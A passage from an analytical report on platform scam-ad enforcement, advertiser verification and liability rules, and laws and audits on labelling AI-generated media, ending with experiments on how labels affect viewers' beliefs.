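Banning an advertiser does less harm on average than letting it continue when p·H is greater than (1 − p)·V, where p is the probability of fraud, H is the harm from letting a fraudster continue, and V is the harm from banning an honest advertiser. This is true once p exceeds V/(V + H), so a 95% threshold is right only if V is 19 times H. Some caution is reasonable, because a ban can ruin a small business that finds its customers on Facebook, and charging more is a milder step for doubtful cases. But if a typical fraudster does as much harm as a wrongful ban, the threshold should be 50%.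 A high threshold is easier to justify from Meta's point of view, since a ban costs it revenue and its users bear most of the losses from fraud.

According to a February 2025 document, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of company revenue, about $135 million in the first half of that year. Meta blocked small advertisers only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some large accounts collected more than 500 strikes and stayed active. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, less than the $3.5 billion it was earning every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk.

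Meta's general ban had also become narrower as staff applied it. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, staff decided that only 23% broke its policies. The rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to a Meta presentation. They included fake concert tickets and job ads from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies. In another case, staff found $250,000 of cryptocurrency ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag the account. A user who read only the ban on deceptive ads would probably have expected it to cover all of these.

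Results in China suggest that much depends on enforcement. About 19% of Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers came from scams and other banned ads. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024, but Meta then disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Reuters describes changes in enforcement over this period but none in the ban itself.

Meta disputes much of this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta later found the true share was lower, but he gave no new figure. He also said the 0.15% was not a hard limit, the China team was always temporary, and Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. According to Stone, Meta removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025, and user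 reports of scam ads fell by 58% in 18 months.

The fall in reports is encouraging but hard to interpret, because people may stop reporting when nothing happens. In 2023, staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

### Checking the advertiser

A platform can avoid most questions about an ad's content by checking who is paying for it. Advertiser identity checks are a general rule, since they work the same way whether the ad contains a deepfake, a stolen photograph or plain text. They are also easy to apply, because an account either has been verified or hasn't. Meta has required such checks for US political ads since 2018, and Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

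Meta's staff accepted that checking every advertiser would reduce fraud, and thought the company could start in any country within six weeks. But they estimated it would cost about $2 billion to implement and reduce revenue by up to 4.8% through lost ads. Meta chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside stronger tools. Stone also said 70% of revenue now came from advertisers Meta considers verified.

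A 2023 Taiwanese law ordered platforms to verify people advertising financial products. Regulators were not satisfied with Meta's response and extended the duty to all advertisers. Meta's staff wrote that the company faced a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. At that rate, fines on 1,900 ads would equal the $342 million a year that Meta was earning in Taiwan from ads that broke its rules. The staff calculated that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying, and Meta complied.

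The available results come from different sources and measure different things.

| Place and period | Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and Singapore, immediately after checks began | Scam ads | Down by as much as 29% | Meta's tests |
| Taiwan, over about a year | Investment scam ads | Down 96% | Taiwan's digital ministry |
| Taiwan, over about a year | Ads impersonating someone | Down 94% | Taiwan's digital ministry |

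The ministry's figures include the effect of its other measures, such as an AI system that scans Meta's ads and a website where citizens report fraud. They may also be too favourable if they rely on searching Meta's ad library. Reuters found that when Japan was considering compulsory checks, Meta's staff worked out which words people there used to search the library, ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up. This removed real scam ads but also made the remaining problem look smaller than it was. Stone said there was nothing misleading about deleting scams.

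Meta's tests also measured how much scam advertising moved to other countries. When an advertiser without verification targeted several countries, Meta's system stopped showing its ads in Taiwan and automatically shifted its budget to showing them more often in the others. Scammers did not have to do anything. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, and staff noted that the harm moved as well. If checks stop 29 of every 100 scam ads in Taiwan and the system shows 20 of those elsewhere, users worldwide see only 9 fewer. Staff concluded that only global checks would prevent this shift.

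Scammers can also get past the checks. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that fraudsters used stolen accounts and AI-made identity documents. Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested the system by running ads that offered a 10% weekly return. Resellers rented him accounts for $30 or less, even though he told them he wanted to run banned ads. More than 20,000 people saw the ads before he told those who replied that it was a test. The checks did, however, stop him from targeting Taiwan or Singapore.

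Meta's ad tool offered to improve his ads with AI-generated people and the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The tool offers honest advertisers the same help, so the use of AI in an ad is weak evidence that the ad is a scam.

Checks on advertisers also do nothing about unpaid posts. Meta estimated in December 2024 that its users faced 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, more than the number of scam ads. In one case, hackers took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter, posted a fake employment badge with her face on it, and persuaded a former colleague to invest C$40,000. Nobody has published figures on how many scammers switch from ads to unpaid posts or private messages once they have to prove their identity.

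Platforms can find some of those posts by using software to compare the faces in them with photographs of well-known people, which is easier than deciding whether AI made the video. The software would have recognised Ronaldo, but it could not have established whether he had agreed to appear. A platform could ask him, or let celebrities register their real endorsements in advance. Singapore has ordered some face checks to protect public figures and said it would extend its requirements. Face matching would not have helped the recruiter, because she is not famous and the scammers were using her own account.

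### Making someone else pay for the loss

Governments can also make companies pay victims, which gives them a reason to prevent fraud without prescribing how. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Reimbursement does not depend on whether the ad was a deepfake. But the banks can only stop payments, and a British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. Fraudsters can also ask for cryptocurrency, which the scheme does not cover.

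Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, is closer to a rule. Banks and telephone companies pay for certain phishing losses if they have neglected listed duties, such as alerting customers to transactions. The framework excludes payments that the victim authorised, so it does not cover most of the investment scams that celebrity deepfakes promote. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in 2025, can apply to banks, telephone companies and digital platforms. It requires the businesses it covers to take "reasonable steps" against scams. Because this is a standard, the largest companies may shape what counts as reasonable, as in Kotowski and colleagues' model.

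Platforms stand to lose more from liability than from fines of the size Meta was expecting. Meta calculated that rules in Europe and Britain making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. It estimated that checking every advertiser in the world would cost about $2 billion plus up to $7.9 billion in lost revenue, or about $9.9 billion at most. If the liability figure is annual, the rules in Europe and Britain alone would almost justify global checks on financial grounds.

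The United States is considering a similar step. On 24 September 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it might update the impersonation rule to address platforms' role in promoting scams. The agency said in its notice that search engines, social media and marketplaces profit from optimising ads "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate", as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). The proposal is at an early stage, and the existing rule still applies only to the impersonators. The notice concerns impersonation of governments and businesses, so it would not by itself extend the rule to cover impersonation of Ronaldo.

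Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* supports the change with evidence that doesn't involve AI. The group found that 120 of 141 passport couriers registered with the State Department used deceptive marketing, such as official-looking names and seals. Google's policy is to label private passport services "Not a government website", but the group found the label on only some ads, which shows that even simple rules need consistent enforcement.

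The main legal objection is Section 230, which also defeated California's requirement that platforms remove election deepfakes. TechFreedom's *FTC's Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* argues that the law protects platforms when they recommend other people's content, and that all but one of the federal appeals court decisions support this reading. It also argues that even the largest platforms could not survive lawsuits over recommendations. The argument is strong for ordinary posts but less convincing for ads, which platforms sell and can inspect before they run, although courts have often applied Section 230 to ads too.

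Requiring platforms to verify advertisers would probably be easier to defend than holding them liable for the content of the ads. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Santa Monica ordinance that barred websites from processing bookings for unlicensed holiday rentals. The court held that the ordinance regulated the websites' own transactions and did not require them to monitor their users' listings. An identity check similarly concerns a sale between the platform and its customer, and the platform can do it before anyone uploads a video.

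## Laws that require labels on all AI-generated media

Several governments now require a visible label or a hidden mark on all AI-generated media, regardless of topic, just as an identity check on an advertiser works the same way whatever the ad shows. The requirement covers an AI picture of a kitten as well as AI videos of a bursting dam or a missile strike.

A general labelling rule like this avoids two problems in the earlier cases. Creators cannot escape it by switching from fake wars to fake floods, and nobody has to judge whether a post is deceptive, as Meta's specialists must before they attach a High Risk label. But the rule depends entirely on whether AI made the file, which a platform can check easily only if something in the file records it.

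### How a label reaches the viewer

Labeling depends on four steps. The company that runs the generator has to embed a mark in the file, and the mark has to survive when people save, edit and upload the file. The platform then has to look for the mark and show viewers a label.

Small failures at each step of labeling compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that generators mark 90% of AI videos, 70% of those marks survive until upload, the platform reads 80% of the surviving marks, and it shows a label for 90% of the marks it reads. Viewers then see a label on 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 45%, of AI videos, although every step works at least 70% of the time. If 95% of marks survived until upload, the total would rise to about 62%.

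A law that binds only the companies that provide AI generators improves the first step but leaves the later steps to companies that may gain little from carrying them out. The laws differ considerably in which steps they cover.

### Metadata, watermarks and classifiers

Content Credentials are the best-known form of signed metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press, develops the standard. A tool that supports it records what made the file and when. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the record came from the company that signed it and that nobody has changed the file since. If a second supporting tool edits the file, it adds its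 own signed record.

A valid signature shows who made a statement about the file, but it does not show that the scene is real, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen. A missing record shows nothing, because most files have never had one.

Metadata is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture, and this is its main weakness. Many services re-encode uploads in another size or format, and the new copy often omits the metadata. Saving a file can also remove it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that the download button on Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept the credentials in the metadata, while the browser's save command produced a file without them. Indicator lost the metadata by saving a video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere. People can therefore remove the metadata without meaning to deceive anyone.

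Platforms may not label an AI-generated image even when its metadata is intact. *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, the body that sets metadata standards for the news industry, found that OpenAI and Google put their AI declaration inside a Content Credentials record, though they use different versions of the standard. Meta AI puts the same declaration in ordinary photo metadata. Instagram seems to read only the ordinary metadata, LinkedIn only Content Credentials, and Pinterest both. A picture from ChatGPT could therefore appear on Instagram without a label, as could a picture from Meta AI on LinkedIn.

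An invisible watermark is part of the picture. The generator shifts many pixels by amounts too small to see, following a pattern that depends on a secret key. A detector with the key measures how closely a picture matches the pattern and reports a watermark when the match is too close to be chance. Copying the picture copies the pattern, so watermarks survive resizing and compression much better than metadata does. Heavy editing weakens them, and processing the picture with another AI model can destroy them.

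Each company's watermark also needs its own detector. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, removed the visible watermarks from five images made with Google's generator, and Google's Gemini still recognised all five. But Google's detector does not recognise other companies' watermarks, so a person who suspects that a picture is AI-generated has to guess which generator made it or try each company's tool in turn. A forger can also use a public detector to check whether a watermark has been removed.

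Marks can also make real media look fake. If someone runs a real photograph through an AI editor that marks all its output, the photograph gets a mark that is accurate but misleading. Meta had a milder version of this problem in 2024, when its "Made with AI" label appeared on photographers' real pictures after minor retouching, so it changed the label's wording.

The third method, a classifier, looks for statistical traces that generators leave in their output, so it can detect files from tools that add no mark. It is less accurate on generators it was not trained on and on heavily compressed copies. It also wrongly flags some authentic files as AI-generated, and a large platform can have many of these errors.

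Suppose people upload a million videos in a day, 50,000 of them made by AI, and a classifier catches 90% of the AI videos while wrongly flagging 2% of the real ones. It labels 45,000 AI videos and 19,000 real ones, so about 30% of its labels are wrong. The company can require stronger evidence before labeling a video. If that cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1% but the classifier then catches only 40% of AI videos, it labels 20,000 AI videos and 950 real ones. Under 5% of the labels are now wrong, but 30,000 AI videos go unlabeled. This trade-off probably partly explains why, as Indicator observed, platforms accept low detection rates for content from other companies' tools and leave disclosure to users.

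In November 2026, X was testing a way to detect and tag AI posts automatically, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*. In December, Instagram put more of the responsibility for labeling on creators, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*.

### What the four laws require

China, the European Union, California and India have all adopted broad labelling laws.

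| Law | Who carries the duty | Main exemptions | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | A service may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks, accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the service keeps a log | No fine of their own; regulators apply existing internet and data laws | In force since 1 September 2025 |
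| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that provide generators; people and organisations that use them professionally | Standard editing; private use; text under editorial control; a lighter duty for art and satire | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force since 2 August 2026; generators had until 2 December to make their output detectable |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Anyone who produces a generator that the public can use in the state; later also large platforms, sites that host models, and makers of cameras and recorders | Minor modifications; video games without user content; assistive technology until 2029 | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | In force for generators; platforms and hosting sites follow on 1 January 2027, device makers in 2028 |
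| India's 2026 amendments to its IT rules | Services that offer AI tools, and large social media platforms | Routine good-faith editing; ordinary documents and teaching material; accessibility aids | Loss of legal immunity for what users post | In force since 20 February 2026 |

China's measures cover the most steps. AI services must embed a hidden label in the file's metadata and add a visible one where the content might confuse the public. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously delete or forge a label. Platforms must check uploads and label them according to the strength of the evidence. They label a file as AI-made if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-made if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-made if neither does but the platform's software finds traces of AI. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues,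 2026) described China as the only country with nationwide rules that strictly require labels on AI content of every kind in any public online space. The paper's data predate the Indian and European duties.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop generators, to mark all output, including text, in a form that machines can read. Deployers, who use AI systems in a professional capacity, must visibly label deepfakes and certain text on matters of public interest. The visible labeling rule is much narrower than the marking rule. An AI-generated picture of a kitten, for example, needs a hidden mark but no visible label.

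Six independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Providers who sign it agree to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Using both makes sense because they fail in different ways. For example, if re-encoding removes the metadata from 60% of files and the watermark from 10%, and the two losses are independent, only 6% of files lose both.

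According to IPTC (2026), signatories also promise to keep existing metadata when someone feeds a marked file into their system, and to forbid users from deliberately removing it. A company can comply with Article 50 without signing, but the law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). The code adds a mostly precise rule to a vaguer legal duty, so an honest company can see what will be enough to comply.

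California has rewritten its AI labeling law several times. The version that took effect on 2 August 2026 applied to generators with more than a million monthly users and required them to offer users a visible label, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). On 30 September the state dropped the user threshold and the visible label requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The law now covers every generator that the public can use in California and requires only a hidden mark.

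The amended text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires the mark to name the company and the system, give the time and date, and include a unique identifier. The mark must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Companies must also give the public a free tool that reads the mark, or direct them to a suitable third-party tool. The legislature said that conflicting visible and hidden information about a file damages trust. Until January, the Act doesn't require anyone to show the information to viewers who don't look for it.

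From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data, show clearly whether the data identify a file as AI-made, and let users inspect them. Platforms may not knowingly strip the data if keeping them is technically feasible. The text of this second law (CalMatters, 2026) limits the duty to data that follow widely adopted specifications, so a platform can ignore a company's private watermark that doesn't work with them. California will then cover all four steps for marks in the common format.

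India's rules define synthetically generated information as audio or visual material that seems authentic and shows a person or event in a way people would probably take for real. Services that offer AI tools must label such material and, where feasible, embed a permanent record in it. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label synthetic uploads. A platform that breaks these rules could lose its immunity, which could cost it far more than California's penalty of about $1.8 million for a single violation that lasts a year.

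### Where judgement comes back in

All of these laws contain terms that need interpretation, even though they sound like pure rules. The clearest example is the European duty to label deepfakes. Under the AI Act, a deepfake is a picture, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that looks or sounds like a real person, thing, place, organisation or event, and that people would wrongly take to be genuine or true. This is wider than the usual meaning, which covers only people. It includes an AI video of a real dam bursting above a real city, but arguably not one of an invented dam above an invented city, even if the caption misleads people about the location.

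Someone also has to decide whether the content would seem authentic. Meta's reviewers had to make a similar judgment, as did anyone applying the Californian election law. An anonymous page can claim that its viewers understood the joke. Because the duty falls only on professional users, a regulator may also have to decide whether a person who earns a little money from a Facebook page is acting professionally.

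Under the exception for artistic work, the maker of a deepfake that is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work must still disclose it, but only in a way that does not spoil the work. This avoids the oversized disclaimer that helped defeat California's election law, but the maker cannot be sure which disclosures are adequate.

Film-makers had found some workable ways to disclose AI use before the law applied. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) describes a BBC documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous that used AI-made faces to hide its interviewees' identities. The narrator explained this at the start, and a caption accompanied each altered face. Another documentary, *Welcome to Chechnya*, put halos over the people with altered faces. Disclosure is harder in fiction. The voice-cloning company Respeecher worried that an obvious label on a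 character's voice would break the audience's immersion.

To limit the need for judgement, California's "minor modification" exception lists eight kinds of edit, including cropping, resizing, sharpening and changes to colour. Using AI to remove a stranger from the background of a holiday photograph isn't on the list, so the edited photograph needs the same mark as a fully AI-generated one, although the mark must record whether the system created or altered the content. Other parts of the Act require more judgement from developers, who must decide what counts as "extraordinarily difficult", what is technically feasible, and whether a product is primarily assistive technology. Falsely claiming the assistive technology exemption carries a penalty of $50,000 per violation.

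Platforms' own rules have the same problem. Gao and colleagues found that only nine of 40 platforms defined AI-generated content, and that the definitions conflicted. TikTok's definition covers anything that machine learning has generated or modified, while Pixiv, a Japanese art site, counts only work made entirely or mostly by AI. If an artist draws a portrait by hand and uses AI to paint the background, the result counts as AI-generated on TikTok but probably not on Pixiv.

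The European Commission promised guidelines to settle many of these points, including who falls within Article 50, which exemptions apply and how the duties work for deepfakes. Such guidance turns parts of the standard into rules.

### Tests of whether labels appear

In 2025, The Washington Post made one video with Sora, confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. According to the AI Incident Database, which reproduces part of the article, no platform kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube gave any indication that the video was artificial. One video cannot establish a failure rate for any platform, but the loss of the same data on all eight suggests that the cause is how the companies process uploads rather than chance.

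Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, was much larger. Over three weeks, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled 169 posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of AI images. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, which is hard to excuse because labelling it requires no cooperation from other companies. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

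The second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on the same five platforms.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was applying Content Credentials more consistently. Results depended on the tool that made the file, the device used to upload it and the platform. The mismatch that IPTC described would explain part of Instagram's poor result, since Instagram did not seem to read the kind of record that OpenAI and Google write. Meta did not appear to add Content Credentials to files from its own website, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

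These two audits took place before the European and Californian duties began, so they show what voluntary promises achieved. Indicator published a third, *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, on 12 August 2026, ten days after both laws took effect. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for the public detectors that the laws call for at 13 companies that seemed to exceed California's threshold of a million users, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney and the audio company ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no detector of their own. Of the other six, only one company's detector correctly identified every image from its own generator.

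Seven of the 13 companies had no tool, which is a poor start for a duty that is so easy to check. The September amendments then let a company comply by pointing users to someone else's tool, and they bar the state from continuing an earlier lawsuit over conduct that the amended Act allows. Some of the seven may therefore never face a penalty.

In October 2026 Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, examined ads on Facebook and Instagram. Its software flagged 3,379 files from 509 brands, or one file in 11, as containing AI media, and only two of them disclosed it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that 70% of the flagged media seemed designed to look real. Resemble has a commercial interest in finding undisclosed AI, and its classifier must make some mistakes. The one-in-11 rate implies that Resemble examined about 37,000 files.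 If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the files without AI media, about 340 of the 3,379 would be false alarms, and the disclosure rate among the rest would still be below 0.1%.

The 3,377 ads did not necessarily break the law. An AI-made kitchen behind a real saucepan may not be a deepfake under the European definition, and many of the ads may never have run in the EU. But the figure suggests that established advertisers, who should be among the most willing to obey a clear rule, had not yet made disclosure a habit, which is a bad sign for the law's early months.

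Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the October 2025 and March 2026 platform tests since the European duties began in August, or a comparable independent test of Chinese platforms. A test of Chinese platforms would be especially useful because they have been legally required to look for marks since September 2025. A tester could post the same marked files there and on services elsewhere to see how much difference the requirement makes.

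### What the tests cannot measure

An audit of this kind measures how often platforms label files that the tester made with well-known tools and did not try to disguise. The rate would be lower for files from someone who removes the mark on purpose. The tests also provide little information about how often platforms label genuine media as AI-made, because a platform that labelled every post would score 100%. A fuller audit would include genuine photographs, some of them lightly edited, and report how many received a label.

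The larger problem is that labelling more media may not reduce harm. Suppose a platform raises its labelling rate from 33% to 67% by adding labels only to cartoons and fantasy landscapes. Its audit score would double, but fakes would deceive just as many people. Labelling realistic fakes might not reduce that number either, since the effect depends on how viewers respond to the labels.

To measure harm, researchers would need to count deceptive fakes before and after a law took effect, weighting each by how many people saw it without a label. Britain might be a useful comparison for France and Germany because people there use the same platforms and the government was still only considering a label mandate in March 2026, according to a briefing listed on Indicator's *AI labels*. If the weighted count fell in France and Germany but not in Britain, the law would be a likely cause. The comparison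 would be less reliable if a platform applied its European labels worldwide, because British users would see them too.

Platforms' written policies are even less direct evidence of harm, but they show what the companies have committed to. Between April and June 2025, Gao and colleagues used software to scrape 2,518 pages from 40 popular social media platforms, and two researchers then checked the pages for relevance. They found that 27 of the 40 platforms explicitly described how they governed AI content.

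| What the platform's pages describe | Platforms, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Applying existing content rules to AI content | 25 |
| Requiring, encouraging or adding AI labels | 18 |
| Offering users education or controls | 17 |
| Controlling the output of the platform's own AI tools | 14 |
| Limiting how users earn money from AI content | 6 |
| Restricting AI content that breaks no other rule | 5 |

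The most common approach is the one that Fisher, Howard and Kira recommend. Fewer than half of the platforms mentioned labels. Only four, Medium, Patreon, Stack Overflow and TikTok, had gathered the main points into a single formal policy, so users of the rest had to piece the rules together from help pages and blog posts. Gao and colleagues did not test enforcement, and results can fall far short of a promise to label, as Instagram's 14% shows.

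The study included only platforms with a service in English. It is a useful baseline because it was done before the four laws applied. If a repeat in 2027 found labels on 35 platforms instead of 18, changes in wording could not explain an increase that large, but the increase would not show that the labels worked.

### Provenance as a minimum

The usual objection to labelling laws is that only honest people comply. Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder* raised this objection to an early version of the Californian law and gave examples. An employee on a fraudulent video call can't upload the call to a detection tool while it is happening, and the fraudster will have avoided the mark anyway. When students make fake nudes of a classmate, everyone may already know the pictures are fake, so a label doesn't help her.

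The second example does not depend on evasion, and better marking would not help, except that a hidden mark may occasionally help trace who made the pictures. Marking AI output also does nothing about old footage with a false caption.

For fakes that work by deceiving, the strength of the objection depends on how many deceivers bother to avoid the mark. A committed deceiver can use a model that adds no mark, including one that runs on a home computer, where anyone with the code can switch the marking off. In the net-benefit formula, this is displacement to another technique. For these deceivers d is close to 1, and h is also close to 1 because the unmarked fake is just as convincing. California partly closes this route from 2027, when a site that hosts models may not knowingly offer one that cannot add the hidden mark, but copies already in circulation will remain usable.

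Many deceivers are careless about watermarks. The fake picture of a captured American pilot that spread on X still carried Google's watermark, so its maker either didn't know about the mark or didn't think anyone would check. Other people share fakes in good faith, and they could learn from a surviving mark that the content is AI-generated before they pass it on. Leibowicz and Cardona, who work at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice with companies and civil society groups, accept that some people will always ignore the rules but don't think this is a reason to do nothing. They want generators to embed signals so that platforms can recognise AI content more easily, and TikTok and the dating app Bumble told them that such signals would help.

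Suppose that a platform applies a minimum of this sort on a day when people post 10,000 realistic AI videos, of which 1,000 are meant to deceive, and that marks survive on 80% of the harmless videos and 30% of the deceptive ones. The platform labels 7,200 harmless videos and 300 deceptive ones. Harmless videos get 96% of the labels, which is the objection to such a rule. But 30% of the deceptive videos now carry a label without any review by staff. Of the 2,500 AI videos without a mark, 700 are deceptive. That is 28%, compared with 10% of all the AI videos. Specialist staff could search this smaller group more productively, provided that a classifier can separate it from the much larger number of genuine videos.

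The marks also make other policies easier to enforce. X's rule on war videos already relies partly on metadata from AI tools, and the Oversight Board wants Meta to use Content Credentials more widely. If platforms can identify an AI-made file from its mark with almost no effort, they can more easily apply a narrow rule on war footage or election ads, and reviewers who apply a general ban on deception have one more piece of evidence.

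Labels on genuine material may eventually matter more than labels on AI output. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described a plan to label all artificial content first and real recordings next. The duty on camera makers in 2028 belongs to the second stage. A photojournalist whose picture of a crowd in Tehran came under suspicion could point to a signed record from the camera, and a signed date would expose an old clip presented as current news. Leaving off the signature would not help deceivers, because they would need to forge one. The benefit will come slowly, because older cameras and existing footage lack these records, and platforms must preserve the ones that do exist.

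The burden falls mostly on people who follow the law. Since September, a student who puts a small image generator online in California has had the same marking duty as Google, although the student can use someone else's verification tool. Audiences may also be misled if they get used to labels and begin to treat unlabelled videos as genuine.

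## Experiments on what AI labels do to viewers

Even labelling every AI-made video on platforms would reduce deception only if viewers noticed the labels, understood them and believed the videos less as a result. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by showing people posts with and without labels and asking what they believe.

### How a post was made, and whether it misleads

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process labels, such as "AI-generated", which describe how content was made, from harm labels, such as "could mislead people", which warn of its possible effects.

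Process labels suit a general labelling rule because both depend only on how a file was made. Applying a harm label takes the same judgement as applying a deception standard. Meta has both a process label, AI Info, and a harm label, High Risk, which it rarely uses.

In October 2023 Wittenberg and colleagues showed 3,223 Americans one social media post each. Every post contained an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-made and misleading. Some participants saw no label, and the rest saw one of four labels. After a short unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

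The "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely answers vary), which would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. In a second experiment with 4,356 people, the strongest label stated that AI had generated the image and that the image could mislead. It lowered belief by 0.34.

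The "AI-Generated" label had no clear effect in either experiment on whether people said they would share the post. The other three labels in the first experiment did reduce sharing. People may share a picture they doubt because it is funny, so a process label can change beliefs without slowing the spread of a fake.

The harm labels look up to twice as strong as the process labels, but the researchers skipped the work of checking images by choosing ones that fact-checkers had already examined. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found platform labels on 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified on four large platforms. If process labels reach 33% of fakes and harm labels reach only 1% of the fakes that deserve them, as in the invented figures for Meta, the process label would lower belief by an average of 0.046 standard deviations across all fakes (0.33 ×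 0.14) and the harm label by 0.003 (0.01 × 0.27).

The wording may also matter less than the American results suggest. For *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each in April 2025 and asked whether the events had really happened. Half of the posts had AI-made or AI-altered images. On a 100-point scale, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in those posts by 9.1 points, and "Misleading" lowered it by 9.3. The smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the two labels differed less than their headings did. Even so, viewers seem to have treated both as a general reason for caution.

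### What labels do to true posts

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, so any doubt a label caused was an improvement. Under a general labelling rule, most labelled posts do not mislead anyone, and doubt about those posts is harmful.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested how AI labels affect readers' ratings of news headlines. About 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines, half true and half false, and ChatGPT had rewritten half of them. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points. The effect was similar for true and false headlines, and for human-written and AI-rewritten ones. A "False" label on the false headlines lowered ratings by 9.33 points.

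Their second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, suggests a reason. The label had no measurable effect on participants who were told that "AI-generated" meant AI had only polished a journalist's text, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. Participants who got no explanation reacted much like those who were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. Broad definitions can therefore mislead viewers. TikTok's definition covers anything that machine learning has modified, so viewers of a lightly edited clip may assume far more AI involvement than there was.

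*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 experiment in which 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union each judged 24 posts. Each post paired an AI-made or human-made image with a true or false claim, with six posts for each of the four combinations. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI images, and one saw some wrong or missing labels.

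Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, raising the rejection rate from 82.1% to 84.9%. But the groups that saw labels also rejected more true claims with AI images and accepted more false claims with human-made images. Their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a measure where zero means guessing. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true.

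The true posts with AI images were partly artificial, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues found too few real ones and had to rewrite captions. Few news agencies illustrate stories with realistic AI images, so the loss of trust in true posts is probably small today. That loss would grow if newsrooms, charities and public agencies began to use such images routinely. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same loss in two larger experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 people in all. Labels lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

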